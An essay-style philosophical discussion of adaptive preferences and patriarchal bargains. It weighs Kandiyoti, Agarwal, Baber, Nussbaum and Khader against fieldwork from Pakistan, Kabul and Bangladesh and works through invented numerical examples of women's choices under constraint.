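Kandiyoti's most striking evidence is the anthropologist Margery Wolf's work on suicide among Chinese women. Rates had been highest among young women, especially new brides, but from the 1930s the rate among women over 45 rose sharply. Wolf attributed the change to sons' new freedom to choose their own wives, which took away the mother-in-law's power and respect. Kandiyoti's model would predict this pattern, but China also went through war and revolution in those decades, so the figures alone can't establish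 the cause.

A woman who defends the old order may therefore be trying to hold men to their obligations under it, whether or not she thinks it was fair. If she broke the rules herself, she would lose her respectability and with it her claim to protection. According to Kandiyoti, women who have to take paid work outside the home may veil more strictly than before to show that they still deserve protection. She also thinks that many Iranian women supported Khomeini's call to keep women at home because it implied that men would take more responsibility for them.

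She applies the same reasoning to the United States. From the 1950s, American men increasingly opted out of the breadwinner role. Some women responded by fighting for equal pay, and others joined anti-feminist movements that tried to bind husbands more tightly to their wives. Including this case partly answers the complaint that scholars analyse only foreign women's compromises.

### Internalisation and the unequal exchange

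Nothing so far requires a deformed preference, since a woman could despise the whole system and still comply for the sake of B. But Kandiyoti wrote that for women under classic patriarchy, the prospect of inheriting the older women's authority also "encourages a thorough internalization" of the system. She thought patriarchal bargains shape even "the more unconscious aspects" of women's sense of themselves, because girls grow up surrounded by the rules. She quoted the sociologist Maxine Molyneux, who denied that false consciousness was the only reason women resist change but accepted that it "can be a factor".

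So the expectation that gives women a reason to comply also encourages them to adopt the norms as their own. A critic of diagnosis may show that a woman had good reasons to comply without showing that she complied only for those reasons or would stop if they disappeared. Suppose the government gave a mother-in-law a pension large enough to live on. She might now let her son and his wife move out if she had wanted the wife's obedience only as insurance for her old age, but she might refuse if she had come to believe that young wives ought to obey. Kandiyoti's model doesn't predict which she would do.

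Readers can easily overlook this part of the article because the word "bargain" suggests someone who knows exactly what she is giving up. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare pair Kandiyoti with Abu-Lughod as writers who rethought the relationship between male dominance and women's agency, but the notes also include the question of whether women's strategies help to reproduce the inequality.

In a note, Kandiyoti thanks two colleagues for pointing out that "bargain" commonly means a deal between more or less equal participants, and admits that this does not fit her usage. She kept the word because "contract" and "deal" did not convey that people could reopen the terms. A bride with no land and no income is hardly in a position to refuse, so getting something in return for her obedience doesn't make the exchange fair.

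Narayan mainly takes up the strategic side of the idea. Her Pirzada women weigh a bundle of things they like and dislike, and can say which are which. Kandiyoti's bargain extends over a lifetime, and by the time a woman receives its benefits, the rules may have changed what she wants. Kandiyoti's account therefore gives less support to the claim that compliant women's preferences are undamaged than the phrase "bargaining with patriarchy" suggests.

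### Bargaining inside the household

Economists who model the family as a negotiation would call L a person's fallback position, meaning how well she could manage if cooperation failed. According to the economist Bina Agarwal, a village woman's fallback position is stronger if she has land, paid work, the use of common forests and pastures, or support from relatives, charities or the state. It also depends on social norms and on what other people think she contributes and needs.

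Agarwal gives the most weight to land. Among the Khasis of north-east India, who pass property down through women, a wife doesn't wait to eat supper if her husband is late. In the north-west, where property passes through men, women live under much tighter restrictions. Upbringing may explain part of this difference, but Agarwal thinks material conditions matter too.

She uses this approach to question Sen's view that inequality within families survives partly because deprived women come to accept it as legitimate. She agrees with him that inequality can exist without protest, but adds that women who don't protest may still question it. Women in Bangladeshi villages told researchers about a woman who stored rice in another woman's house to hide it from her own husband, and another who had a neighbour raise a goat for her. In north-west Pakistan, wives secretly sold household grain, which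 they considered fair payment for their work and their husbands considered theft.

Agarwal also doubts that women who put their families first are simply being selfless. Mothers in northern India often favour sons over daughters, and she asks why a selfless mother would do so. Self-interest is a more obvious motive for a mother who expects to depend on her son in widowhood.

These examples show that it is risky to infer what a woman believes from how she behaves in front of her husband. They don't show how common internalisation is, because women who had wholly accepted a norm would not hide rice and so would not appear among the examples. Agarwal thinks that women may believe some of the norms that benefit men, such as the idea that child care is women's work, while opposing men's control of the cash. Some norms are also so taken for granted that nobody discusses or disputes them, and Agarwal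 calls these "doxa", a term she borrows from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu.

Covert resistance can also amount to very little power. Agarwal mentions women in Sri Lanka who made coir (coconut fibre) and hid their earnings in several places, so that after a beating they could reveal one and keep the rest. *Rose-Tinted Patriarchy* argues that feminist scholars have emphasised women's agency and "hidden power" since the 1970s without improving anyone's understanding of patriarchy as it actually exists. That is too harsh on Agarwal, who wants women to have land because hiding money is such a poor substitute. But it is a fair warning against judging how well a woman is doing only by whether she has a strategy.

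### Fieldwork in Sindh, Kabul and Bangladesh

Agha (2015), in *Women Bargaining with Patriarchy in Rural Pakistan*, tested how well Kandiyoti's model fits six villages in the Khairpur district of Sindh. Over four months in 2012 she observed village life, held three group discussions and interviewed women aged 15 to 30. The women tried to win their in-laws' approval by working hard in the house, having children and earning a little extra from crafts, such as weaving mats from date-palm leaves. Agha argues that this behaviour, which an outsider might take as plain evidence of subordination, was also a survival strategy in a place where poverty left the women few other sources of security.

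Agha thinks the women internalise a culture that subordinates them, rather than only pretending to accept it, and reproduce it when they are older by oppressing younger women. That oppression is weaker evidence of internalisation than it looks, because a woman who privately thought the system unjust might still insist on the power over younger women that it offered her in return for her earlier obedience. Agha's interviews also could not follow the women into middle age, when some of them might treat their sons' wives better than they had been treated.

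In *Cultural Values or Universal Rights?*, Kabeer and Khan (2014) studied twelve Hazara minority women in Kabul who had borrowed from microfinance organisations, and found that women who complied in similar ways gave different reasons. Farah, aged 24, anticipated her husband's wishes so that he would have no excuse to criticise her, and she regarded this as part of being a good wife. Layla asked permission to go out because she was afraid of her husband, who beat her. Naghma stayed in a violent marriage because she would lose her children if she left. Only Farah's account points clearly to internalisation, and even hers has limits. She supported a proposed law that would require a wife to get her husband's permission before leaving the house, but said "I would pick a fight" when the interviewer asked what she would do if her own husband forbade her to go out for salt.

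Some of the women hoped the law would make men honour their duty to provide, much as Kandiyoti would predict of women whose bargain is failing. Others wanted courts and police to hold men to account, and the smallest group objected to men's privileges as such. Seven of the twelve had lived in Iran, and many said life was better there. When Naghma reported her husband to the police in Iran, they made him apologise, but he beat her again two months later. Kabeer and Khan think such experiences helped the women criticise arrangements they might once have taken for granted. A sample of twelve women from two poor neighbourhoods of one city is far too small to show how many Afghan women hold any of these views, but it does show that apparent acceptance can conceal several kinds of preference.

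Change in Bangladesh has gone further. *Multiple pathways to personhood* (Kabeer, 2025) describes women who reinterpreted the norms, without giving up their religion, to persuade those in authority in their families to let them earn an income. Families once preferred sons so strongly that many more girls than boys died in early childhood, but girls are now more likely than boys to survive those years. Mothers made great efforts to educate their daughters, hoping the girls would find decent jobs and have a say in whom they married.

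Under the rules of classic patriarchy, a mother would be expected to invest in her sons. When another route to security opened up, many Bangladeshi mothers took it, at least on their daughters' behalf. That counts against the idea that their earlier compliance had left them unable to want anything better. But an educated daughter may also be able to support her mother, so some of these women may have been adjusting to new terms without questioning the old ones.

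### Kandiyoti's later view

In MERIP's roundtable *Gender Politics and Scholarship* (2025), Kandiyoti recalled that the Arab uprisings had made her see her account of patriarchy as outdated. She had been writing about violence that families and villages hushed up, but now she saw public violence, often by strangers and sometimes with the state's approval, such as the forced virginity tests of women demonstrators in custody in Egypt. She coined the term "masculinist restoration" for attempts to reimpose male dominance by force once people no longer take it for granted.

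She has not given up the idea of the bargain itself. At the roundtable she said that trading obedience for male protection still had "quite a few buyers" among women who support Donald Trump. Kandiyoti (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Secularism in Turkey*, offers a similar explanation of why poorer Turkish women voted for the ruling AKP, a conservative party with Islamist roots. The party had expanded welfare payments, most of which went to women, and it promised to protect those who accepted their vocation as mothers and homemakers. In her view, rising and often unpunished violence against women caused such fury in Turkey because the government was breaking its promise of protection.

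## Can the standard cases be explained as rational choices?

Kandiyoti thought that women under classic patriarchy had good reasons to comply and also came to hold its norms as their own. In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, H. E. Baber (2017) argues that good reasons alone can explain the women's choices in Nussbaum's cases. Baber thinks that Jayamma, Vasanti and the women of Andhra Pradesh wanted better lives all along and settled for what they believed they could get. She accepts that preferences sometimes adapt, but thinks this happens much less often than Nussbaum and Khader suppose.

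Baber first made this case in a 2007 article defending preferentism, the view that a person is better off the higher her situation falls in her own ranking of possible situations. If Jayamma really preferred her low wage to a higher one, a preferentist would have to say that a raise would do her no good. Baber answers that Jayamma never preferred the lower wage.

### Preferring what one does not crave

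Baber thinks critics of preferentism confuse preference with desire. A woman who would rather stay with a violent husband than sleep in the street may desire neither. She is badly off either way, and her preference only shows which option is worse for her.

Baber also treats a preference as a disposition to choose. Someone prefers x to y if she would choose x over y after due deliberation, given all the relevant information. She needn't feel any pull towards x, and may not know that she prefers it. A student who signs up for Spanish because she has never heard of Sanskrit might prefer Sanskrit.

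Baber's own diet is a more everyday example. She has stopped craving bread and cheese, and walks past them at the supermarket out of habit. But she would eat them if they didn't make her gain weight, so she still prefers them to vegetables and tofu. A convincing low-calorie Stilton would make her better off, even though she isn't longing for one. She uses this to explain why improving a person's life is better than getting the person used to it. If all that mattered were having no frustrated desires, getting rid of a desire would be as good as satisfying it.

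Baber reads the fable of the fox and the grapes, Elster's model case, in the same way. On her account, the fox would have jumped for the grapes at any point if they had come within reach, so his preference never changed and he only deceived himself about it. She also doesn't share Elster's admiration for people who deliberately train themselves to want less. She suggests that self-deception may be the better strategy because it takes less effort.

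### Baber's rankings

In Baber's account, Jayamma would most like a better job and no feelings of outrage or frustration, then her current lousy job without those feelings, and last the same job with them. She can't get the better job, so she can only change how she feels about the one she has, and she sensibly chooses not to stew over it. She has seen how things go for other women in her position and expects the same for herself.

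The epigraph to Nussbaum's chapter, from Rabindranath Tagore's story "Letter from a Wife", fits both readings of Jayamma. The wife writes that neglect does not seem unjust to people with low self-regard, which is close to Nussbaum's diagnosis. But she adds that a woman who can't change the rules would suffer pointlessly if she noticed the injustice, and this closely matches Baber's view.

Vasanti's first choice was a home and basic necessities with no beatings. Her second was a home and necessities with occasional beatings, and her last was to have neither but be free of beatings. She believed that only the last two were open to her. She chose the option that included abuse, but she didn't prefer abuse to safety. Dear Future Historians' *On Preferentism* (2025), a student essay on Baber's 2007 article, adds that Vasanti could expect her position to improve once she had children, until her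 husband's vasectomy ended that hope. Her family then took her in, contrary to custom, and she got her first choice.

Baber rejects the objection that preferring beatings to destitution is itself a sign of damage. She says she would have the same preference, and she suspects that many comfortable people would too, if they were honest.

On this reading, the women of Andhra Pradesh lacked information. Nothing had ever improved in their village, so they reasonably inferred that nothing would, and saw no point in getting upset. The government programme taught them what was possible, and they began to agitate for things they would have chosen all along. Baber doubts that, before the programme, they would have said they enjoyed malnutrition and didn't care for clean water.

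Some evidence from elsewhere in India suggests that women can become more assertive for reasons of this kind. Crooked Timber's *New Work on Gender and Development* discusses a book by the political scientist Soledad Artiz Prillaman, who found that women who joined microcredit self-help groups became more active in politics in ways other than voting. Prillaman attributes this to the social connections the women made. The women may have wanted the same things as before and had a better chance of getting them, though a group that meets regularly can also change what its members want.

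### A worked example

An invented example shows how the argument works. Asha values a home without beatings at 100, a home with beatings at 40 and destitution at 0. If she leaves her husband, her family will take her in with probability p, and otherwise she will be destitute. The expected value of leaving is

100 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 100p

so leaving pays only if 100p > 40, which means that p must exceed 0.4. Asha puts p at 0.1. Leaving is then worth 10 to her and staying is worth 40, so she stays. Later an aunt tells her that the family would almost certainly have her back. Asha raises p to 0.9, which makes leaving worth 90, and she goes. She values all three outcomes exactly as she did before.

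Meena, also invented, puts p at 0.1 and stays too. But she has come to think that beatings don't matter, and she values both homes at 40. Leaving is worth 40p to her, which is at most 40, so she would gain nothing by leaving even if she were certain that her family would take her in. A visitor who met the two women before the aunt did would see both of them staying and couldn't tell which one thought that beatings don't matter.

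The visitor could learn more by waiting to see what they did after the aunt's news, and Baber relies on similar evidence. She points out that Nussbaum's women took better options once they were convinced these were real. That is good evidence that they weren't like Meena, but preferences can be deformed to different degrees. Suppose Leela values a safe home at only 60, because years of violence have half persuaded her that life without it wouldn't be so different. She leaves only if p exceeds two-thirds. At 0.9 she leaves, as Asha does, since leaving is worth 54. At 0.5 Asha would leave and Leela would stay. So a woman who takes an almost certain offer may still have lowered her estimate of what she was missing, and an observer would need to see how she responds to doubtful offers to tell.

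Besides reporting a fact, the aunt might have persuaded Meena that nobody should have to put up with beatings. Meena might then value the safe home at 100 and leave as well. She would look just like Asha, although her preferences had changed. This is a problem for Baber's reading of Andhra Pradesh, where the programme may have both informed the women and changed their view of what they were entitled to.

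A low p may also be unjustified. Baber says Vasanti's pessimism about her family was justified, since the odds really were poor. But another woman might put p at 0.1 because she thinks herself so worthless that nobody would want her back. Oppression would then have distorted her belief about her chances rather than her preferences.

### The Stockholm hostages

Baber contrasts Nussbaum's cases with one in which she thinks preferences did change. On 23 August 1973 Jan-Erik Olsson walked into a Stockholm bank with a submachine gun and took four employees hostage in a siege that lasted six days, according to The Star's *Enduring myth of Stockholm Syndrome* (2023). Some hostages became attached to Olsson and his accomplice, Clark Olofsson, and defended them after the siege. One of these hostages, Kristin Enmark, begged the prime minister to let her leave with the robbers, and later became friends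 with Olofsson. Baber quotes her as saying in 2009 that in such a situation "all your values, the morals you have, change in some way". Vasanti got away when she had the chance, but Baber says the hostages did not jump at the chance to escape.

Enmark's behaviour is not such a clear case of changed preferences. Smithsonian magazine's *The Six-Day Hostage Standoff That Gave Rise to 'Stockholm Syndrome'* quotes her as saying during the siege that the hostages were more afraid of the police than of the robbers. She also complained that the police had pointed guns at the robbers with the hostages in the line of fire, and she claims to have built a rapport with her captors as a strategy, according to the encyclopedia entry *Stockholm syndrome*. Olofsson had promised that nothing would happen to her. "I decided to believe him," she wrote later, in a passage quoted by The Local, adding that she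 was 23 and feared for her life.

Baber's own method fits this case quite well. Enmark may have ranked being set free first, driving off with the robbers second and a gun battle in the bank last, and asked to leave with the robbers because she thought she could not get her first choice. Her later refusal to testify against them, recounted in Salon's *Is Stockholm syndrome real?* (2017), is better evidence that her values had changed, because she was no longer in danger. But she may have refused out of gratitude to someone she believed had protected her.

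Nils Bejerot, the psychiatrist who came up with the diagnosis, described the hostages as brainwashed after one of them, a bank clerk named Enmark, had criticised him on Swedish radio for endangering their lives. So he was explaining away a complaint about himself. Baber calls it patronising and insulting to say that poor women have deformed preferences, but she accepts a similar diagnosis of Enmark without much question.

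### Does Baber win by definition?

If a woman's preference is what she would choose with all the relevant information, then an attachment to deprivation that she would give up if she had that information is not a preference. Many of the cases other philosophers call deformed preferences therefore count as mistakes due to missing information. Baber allows that deformed preferences are still possible, because some women might know all about other ways of living and still prefer a code that subordinates wives.

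Part of this dispute is only about words. Where Nussbaum says that false beliefs have distorted a woman's preferences about schooling, Baber would say that the woman chooses little schooling because she is misinformed, not because she prefers it. They could agree about everything the woman thinks and does, and about what to tell her.

The definition causes more trouble when information changes what someone cares about. Suppose Meena reads a pamphlet about women's rights and comes to value a safe home at 100. She would have chosen the safe home if informed, so Baber seems committed to saying that Meena preferred it all along and that she and Asha never differed. But Asha only needed a fact about her family, while Meena had to change her mind about how much beatings matter. The same problem arises in the Stockholm case. If six days with the robbers count as information about them, the hostages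 may always have been disposed to side with captors who treated them well, in which case their preferences didn't change either. Baber needs a way to distinguish learning about an option from changing what one values.

Baber counts ignorance of other moral codes, which she calls "normative ignorance", as a lack of relevant information. She uses it to explain why many women say in surveys that it is acceptable for a husband to beat his wife. A woman who has never come across another code may obey her own because she thinks it is right. Baber insists that this woman's preferences aren't deformed, though her choices don't reflect what she would prefer if she knew more.

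But someone who accepts her own subordination because she grew up with no other idea of how to live is very close to someone who has internalised a norm. Baber seems to have reintroduced deformation as a fault in people's moral beliefs. Her description is politer, since nobody can be blamed for not knowing about a moral code she has never encountered. It also suggests that the remedy is as easy as providing information, but that may not be enough. A villager who learns that women in the city go out without asking their husbands may conclude that those women are shameless. If Baber replies that the villager still doesn't know that the city women are right, she is relying on a standard of value that doesn't come from the villager's preferences.

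Nussbaum makes a similar point about Lila Datania's videos, which gave poor women confidence as well as information. She observes that we wouldn't call the videos' effect progress if they had taught the women to hide in the house all day, and she doubts that a purely formal test could distinguish the two kinds of video.

The utilitarian philosopher Richard Brandt attempted such a test. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", repeated reflection on the facts with no pressure from authority and no evaluative language. Brandt thought this would remove, for example, an aversion to marrying someone of another race, because people pick it up from their culture without any experience of such a marriage. Nussbaum replies that an untutored child might also lack an aversion to cruelty, so a method that removes everything people learn from their culture removes too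 much. Baber asks for less than Brandt. She wants the woman to know what other codes there are and then choose for herself. This position is consistent, but a preferentist who takes it has to accept that a fully informed woman who prefers subordination is better off subordinated.

Baber's account answers Nussbaum's objection that subjective welfarists can't criticise a wage Jayamma has accepted. Baber can say that Jayamma is badly off because the options open to her are ones she ranks low. But the kiln owner presumably prefers to pay her less, and his preferences count too. Baber acknowledges that preferentism doesn't settle who should be better off at whose expense, and that a preferentist needs a further principle of fairness to do so.

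### Who is guessing about whom?

Nussbaum wrote that Jayamma seemed to lack the concept of herself as a person with rights. Baber calls this "highly speculative" because, she says, Nussbaum had not discussed with any of the women what they thought their rights were. The complaint is reasonable, but Nussbaum at least hedged, and she had met the women she described. Baber is sure that Jayamma would jump at a better job, though in Nussbaum's account nobody offers her one. Baber also argues that Jayamma probably reasons as a sensible gambler would, on the ground that she "is a rational, informed chooser", which is what Baber and Nussbaum disagree about.

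Baber has better evidence in the other cases. Vasanti left when she found she could, and the village women asked for clean water once they thought they might get it. But Baber overstates this evidence when she writes that Nussbaum reports no change of heart. According to Nussbaum, Vasanti at one time had no idea that her husband was violating her rights, and later came to hold very firm views about her bodily integrity. Her values may have changed as well as her prospects. Deprivation could also have affected the village women's preferences without making them dislike clean water. They might have thought it pleasant enough, but not worth the trouble of confronting officials.

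Baber's strongest point may be that, without evidence to the contrary, it makes sense to assume Jayamma would rather be healthy than sick and better paid than worse paid, since nearly everyone would. An observer who starts from that assumption needs to say little about Jayamma's state of mind, and a good deal less than Nussbaum's diagnosis requires.

But presuming that adaptation is rare would be a mistake. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons*, asked people to judge a possible rise or fall in tuition fees, and varied how large it was and how likely it seemed. When participants had a lot at stake, they judged an outcome more desirable the more likely it seemed, even if it was unfavourable. Baber could reply that these people adjusted their feelings but would still have chosen lower fees if given the choice. That may be right, but the experiment suggests that ordinary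 people readily persuade themselves to like what they expect to get, which seems to be a reason to look for adaptation among the comfortable as well as the deprived.

People can also adapt to deprivation and still be rational. *Adaptive Preferences*, the survey about a woman who endures domestic violence, found that people often thought she had adapted and still tended to see her attitudes as rational and free. Ingram (2020), in *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women*, describes women who have access to small loans but keep pretending to be subordinate to their husbands, because they want both the money and the approval that submission earns them. Ingram thinks neither Nussbaum nor Baber explains these women properly. Their pretence begins as a strategy, but living by deceit divides their sense of who they are and blurs the line between rational choice and rationalisation. If Ingram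 is right, a woman may be unable to say whether she is choosing rationally or rationalising.

### If the preference did change, is that bad?

Baber defends the women by denying that their preferences changed. The philosopher Donald Bruckner thinks a preference can change in response to a person's options and still be rational. People generally have some reason to pursue what they prefer, and in his view they don't lose it because their options helped to shape the preference. Whether the preference is rational depends on whether they endorse it when they reflect on it. Bruckner's *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011) replies to Ben Colburn, who thinks preferences formed by covert influences are defective. There Bruckner adds that a person should reflect on how she came by the preference as well as on what it is a preference for. He sees nothing wrong with someone discovering the real cause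 of her taste for ice cream and still liking ice cream.

On this view, someone could explain to Jayamma how the kiln's customs had lowered her expectations, then ask whether she still accepted the wage. She would make the final judgment, which respects her more than a diagnosis made without her. But people use the norms they already have when they reflect. Meena might think carefully and still endorse her indifference to beatings because she believes a good wife shouldn't mind them. Bruckner recognises that not just any reflection will do, and that requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding, but he leaves open what would be enough.

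*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) reports that Dale Dorsey goes further and calls adaptation a red herring. Dorsey leaves open whether the typical cases are bad, but argues that if they are, something other than adaptation must explain it, such as the harm done by what the person prefers. Nussbaum's example of the short man who gives up on basketball supports this, since he has adapted and nothing is wrong. And if it is bad for Meena to be indifferent to beatings, it would be just as bad for a rich woman who had always been indifferent to them and so had not adapted.

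Adaptation might still be a reason to distrust preferences as evidence of what is good for people. If Meena would have come to accept whatever marriage she found herself in, her acceptance of this one gives us very little evidence about whether it is good for her. This doesn't contradict Dorsey, because it leaves open whether the preference is bad. But it explains why Sen and Nussbaum were wary of relying on what deprived people say they want.

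*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies more directly that some adaptive preferences involve a mistake in reasoning. Suppose a man with a long commute ranks fuel efficiency above a handsome interior, and then learns that he can't buy the efficient car. That gives him a good reason to buy the other car, but not to decide that fuel efficiency matters less than he thought, because his commute is as long as ever. The fox makes the same kind of mistake when he changes his opinion of how grapes taste because he can't reach them.

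This account explains what is wrong with the fox without appealing to a list of what is good for foxes. It would also apply to Leela if she had once valued a safe home at 100 and lowered that value only because she couldn't get one. But it is harder to apply to people who have been deprived since childhood. A girl who grew up expecting women to earn less may never have had a higher opinion of her own work to revise.

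## How can a reasonable trade-off be told from a deformed preference?

Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) defines adaptive preferences without requiring that a preference has changed or that the person reasoned badly. A girl who grew up expecting women to earn less could therefore have one even if she hasn't made the fox's mistake. Khader accepts much of the charge of disrespect. She thinks oppressed people generally choose reasonably within narrow limits, and that Nussbaum portrays women as victims of backward cultures. But she keeps the concept because she thinks people's wants "can become deformed by bad circumstances" (quoted in Baber).

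### Khader's definition

Khader calls a preference inappropriately adaptive when it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it under conditions that don't favour basic flourishing, and "we believe people might be persuaded" to change it if they examined it and lived in better conditions. This definition leaves out harmless adjustments like that of the short man who gives up on basketball.

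Khader also doesn't require the unconscious process that Elster described. Robeyns reports in LibreTexts that Khader thinks some of the cases people usually call adaptive don't fit Elster's model.

Much depends on what basic flourishing is, and Khader deliberately says little about it. She wants a vague and minimal standard that people from different cultures could work out together without first agreeing on metaphysics. Lemay (2020), in *Erreur de diagnostic*, observes that this protects Khader from the objections critics have made to Nussbaum's list but also weakens the standard. The weakness hardly matters when someone is hungry or beaten. It matters more for Amal, the Egyptian woman who trained herself to be shy, because a vague standard won't settle whether her shyness is an achievement or a loss of confidence.

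The third part of the definition comes in two versions. The one above, which the philosopher Ann Cudd quotes in her review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is about whether people might still change the preference. The version Lemay quotes is about whether the person would have formed it in good conditions. A woman of seventy who has eaten after the men all her life might go on doing so even with plenty of food in the house. She probably wouldn't have formed this preference in better conditions, so it is adaptive on the version Lemay quotes. But if nobody could now persuade her to change, it isn't adaptive on the version Cudd quotes. It would be odd if a preference stopped being adaptive once deprivation had affected someone most deeply.

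Khader cares whether a woman would now change her preference if she thought it over in better conditions, because if she would, outsiders can help her without coercing her. They can also find out that they were wrong, because she may keep the preference. In the book Khader avoids saying that bad conditions cause these preferences, since that might make people sound like mere victims. By 2012 she was willing to call the preferences causally related to oppression, for example when they would disappear if the person had better conditions or knew the facts. Cudd reports that Khader admits some people don't prefer flourishing at all, and that these are the difficult cases for her theory.

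### Three ways to get it wrong

Khader thinks explaining how outsiders misread reasonable preferences is more important than saying exactly what flourishing is. One mistake, which she calls "psychologizing the structural", is to treat a shortage of options as a trait of the person. Suppose a woman leaves her children with their grandmother and goes abroad to clean houses. A neighbour might make this mistake by deciding that she cares more about money than about her children, when there may have been no work at home that paid enough to feed a family. Lemay mentions migrant domestic workers as people doing their best between two bad options. The neighbour can't infer from the woman's choice to leave that she would turn down a decent job in her own town.

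Another mistake is to miss that someone gave up one good to get another. Khader's example is a woman who has unprotected sex with her husband despite the risk of HIV. She accepts the risk because she would lose her income and physical safety if she made him angry, not because she is indifferent to it or lacks the nerve to stand up for herself. An observer can miss this trade-off by treating flourishing as a single quantity and concluding that she has chosen less of it.

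To use invented numbers, agreeing to unprotected sex gives her 3 points of health and 7 of security (income and safety), while refusing gives her 8 of health and 2 of security. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Neither option dominates the other here, though one with 8 points of health and 7 of security would dominate both if it were available to her. A health worker who recorded only health would see only that she took 3 points when she could have had 8.

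But the way she weighs these goods could still be deformed. Let w be the weight she gives her health, between 0 and 1, and 1 − w the weight she gives her security. She agrees if

3w + 7(1 − w) > 8w + 2(1 − w)

which simplifies to w < 0.5. So a woman whose w is 0.45 and a woman whose w is 0.05 both agree. Now suppose a local group offers shelter and some work, so that refusing leaves a woman with 4 points of security where she had 2 before. Agreeing is then better only if w is below 0.375. The woman at 0.45 now refuses, but the woman at 0.05 would go on agreeing until refusing cost her almost no security. She is making a trade-off too, and she may have learned to count her own health for next to nothing. An observer who has found a trade-off therefore hasn't ruled out a deformed preference.

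Cudd finds the HIV example odd. She thinks physical security could easily be the crucial good, since the woman may be choosing a later death from HIV over an earlier one from starvation or assault. If so, both options threaten her survival, and the problem is simply that she has no safe one. A literacy programme in Bangladesh provides a clearer case. According to Lemay, Nussbaum thought women took little part in it because they didn't value education enough. The political scientist Brooke Ackerly found that they were putting their children's education first, for the sake of economic security. The women did value education, but they were giving up their own for their children's.

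The remaining mistake is to see deprivation in an unfamiliar way of living well. A visitor who has always lived alone might pity a widow who shares a bedroom with three grandchildren, and take her cheerfulness for resignation. The widow may think that people sleep alone because nobody wants them. Still, the family may be unable to afford another room, and the widow may enjoy the company while wishing for more space.

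Partly because of Mahmood's work in Cairo, Lemay doubts that anyone can define adaptive preferences by a conception of the good that holds across cultures, but still wants to keep the idea of adaptive preferences. It is hard to see how an observer could do without such a conception. The observer needs some standard to decide whether the widow's crowded room is a deprivation, and if that standard comes entirely from her community, the observer can't criticise anything the community approves of.

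### Undervaluing oneself in one domain

Khader also rejects what she calls the "adaptive self view", which she attributes to Sen, Nussbaum and the philosopher Anita Superson, among others. On this view, people with adaptive preferences generally fail to want what is good for them, or to feel entitled to it. Khader thinks the failure is selective. A woman might believe she deserves less food than her husband and still fight him over their daughter's schooling. An outsider who noticed only her belief about food would underestimate her and overlook the resistance that useful help could build on.

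Cudd agrees that this is important but doubts that these theorists had missed it. Nussbaum describes Jayamma as accepting her wage but fiercely defending her bodily integrity, which supports Cudd. But Lemay reads Nussbaum as suggesting that adaptive preferences affect all of a person's agency. Nussbaum's cases may be better on this point than some of her general statements.

Someone who resists some kinds of unfair treatment but not others may be making a reasonable trade-off or may have a deformed preference. Jayamma stood up for her body, so she can't have thought herself worthless, and this makes it more likely that she kept quiet about money because she expected to lose. But she would have behaved the same way if she had come to undervalue only her work. To tell which was true, an observer would need to know what she did about money when she had a good chance of winning.

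Lemay follows Khader's 2013 article, *Identifying Adaptive Preferences in Practice*, in dividing adaptive preferences into four kinds. In the first, the paradigm case, a person has internalised her oppression, such as a woman who eats less because she thinks she doesn't deserve the food. Khader thinks that thorough internalisation may be rare. In the second, a person goes along with oppressive norms but remains critical of them, as the Pirzada women do when they joke about the burqa. In the third, a person puts one value ahead of another because she can't have both. In the fourth, she doesn't know that what she is doing is bad for her.

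The woman who risks HIV was supposed to be an example of someone outsiders misread, yet this classification treats people who make trade-offs like hers as one kind of people with adaptive preferences. Khader can say that outsiders mistakenly think something is wrong with the woman, when her situation is what needs public attention. That is consistent, but it stretches the meaning of "preference" a long way.

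### Questions for an observer

Khader's definition and warnings suggest an order in which an observer could ask questions, starting with the woman's situation and leaving her state of mind until later:

1. Is she losing something basic, by a standard that people who live as she does could accept? If not, there is nothing to diagnose.
2. What else could she do, and what would happen if she did it?
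3. What does she get in exchange, and is any other option open to her at least as good in every respect and better in one?
4. Does she know what her choice is likely to cost?
5. Would she take a better option if she believed it was real, and how much better would it have to be?
6. Does she put herself last in everything, or only in this?

Jenson (2018) gives a hard case in *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs*. A mother marries off her ten-year-old daughter. She knows that child marriage is harmful, and doesn't think marrying at ten is good for her daughter. But she can't feed the girl, who will survive only if she marries a man with money.

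The loss is certainly basic. If the mother refuses the marriage, her daughter may starve. If she agrees, the girl eats, but will probably lose her schooling and may become pregnant dangerously young. Neither option is better in every respect, and the mother knows what both involve. By the fourth question, the observer can fully explain her choice without assuming that poverty has affected her judgement. An agency could test this explanation by giving the family a reliable supply of food. If it is right, the wedding won't happen.

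Suppose the food arrives and the mother goes ahead with the marriage anyway. The observer should return to the second question before concluding that the mother has internalised a norm. The mother may doubt that the deliveries will last, or fear that no decent man will want her daughter later if she turns this one down. If she has neither worry and still thinks a girl of ten belongs with a husband, hunger doesn't explain her preference. The observer could also ask how she treats her sons. A mother who feeds her sons and marries off her daughter may think girls matter less, or she may be relying on the boys to support her in old age, as Agarwal suggested of mothers in northern India.

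The answers to these questions about the mother don't settle whether anyone should allow the marriage. Most of the harm falls on the girl, who is ten. An official could accept that the mother had chosen reasonably and still stop the wedding, provided he made sure the girl was fed. Cudd suggests something similar for Khader's difficult cases, the people who don't prefer flourishing. She thinks it would help to look at how their preferences harm others by reinforcing oppression.

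An observer can put the same questions to people who are much better off. Lemay mentions a Western woman who has cosmetic surgery, at some risk to her health, to meet patriarchal standards of beauty. She has other options and is unlikely to starve if she takes them. What she gains may be worth having, but her choice needs more explaining than the mother's. If observers asked everyone these questions, they might diagnose fewer poor women and more comfortable ones, which would partly answer the complaint about selective diagnosis.

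The second part of Khader's definition could exempt the surgery patient, however, since she presumably grew up with enough food, schooling and medical care. Khader could avoid this by judging a person's conditions separately for each area of life. The patient formed her view of her looks under heavy pressure about them, however good the rest of her upbringing was. Khader already thinks that people undervalue themselves in some areas and not others, so she has good reason to judge their conditions in the same way.

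### If the choice is rational, why call the preference adaptive?

Superson and Khader disagree about whether a choice can be rational and still arise from an inappropriately adaptive preference. Khader thinks it can, and that in such cases outsiders should try to change the conditions, not the preference. Cudd asks why anyone would call such a preference adaptive, since it seems to her that nothing is wrong with it and the person has simply made a choice under bad conditions.

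The mother's ranking supports Cudd:

fed and unmarried ≻ fed and married ≻ unfed and unmarried.

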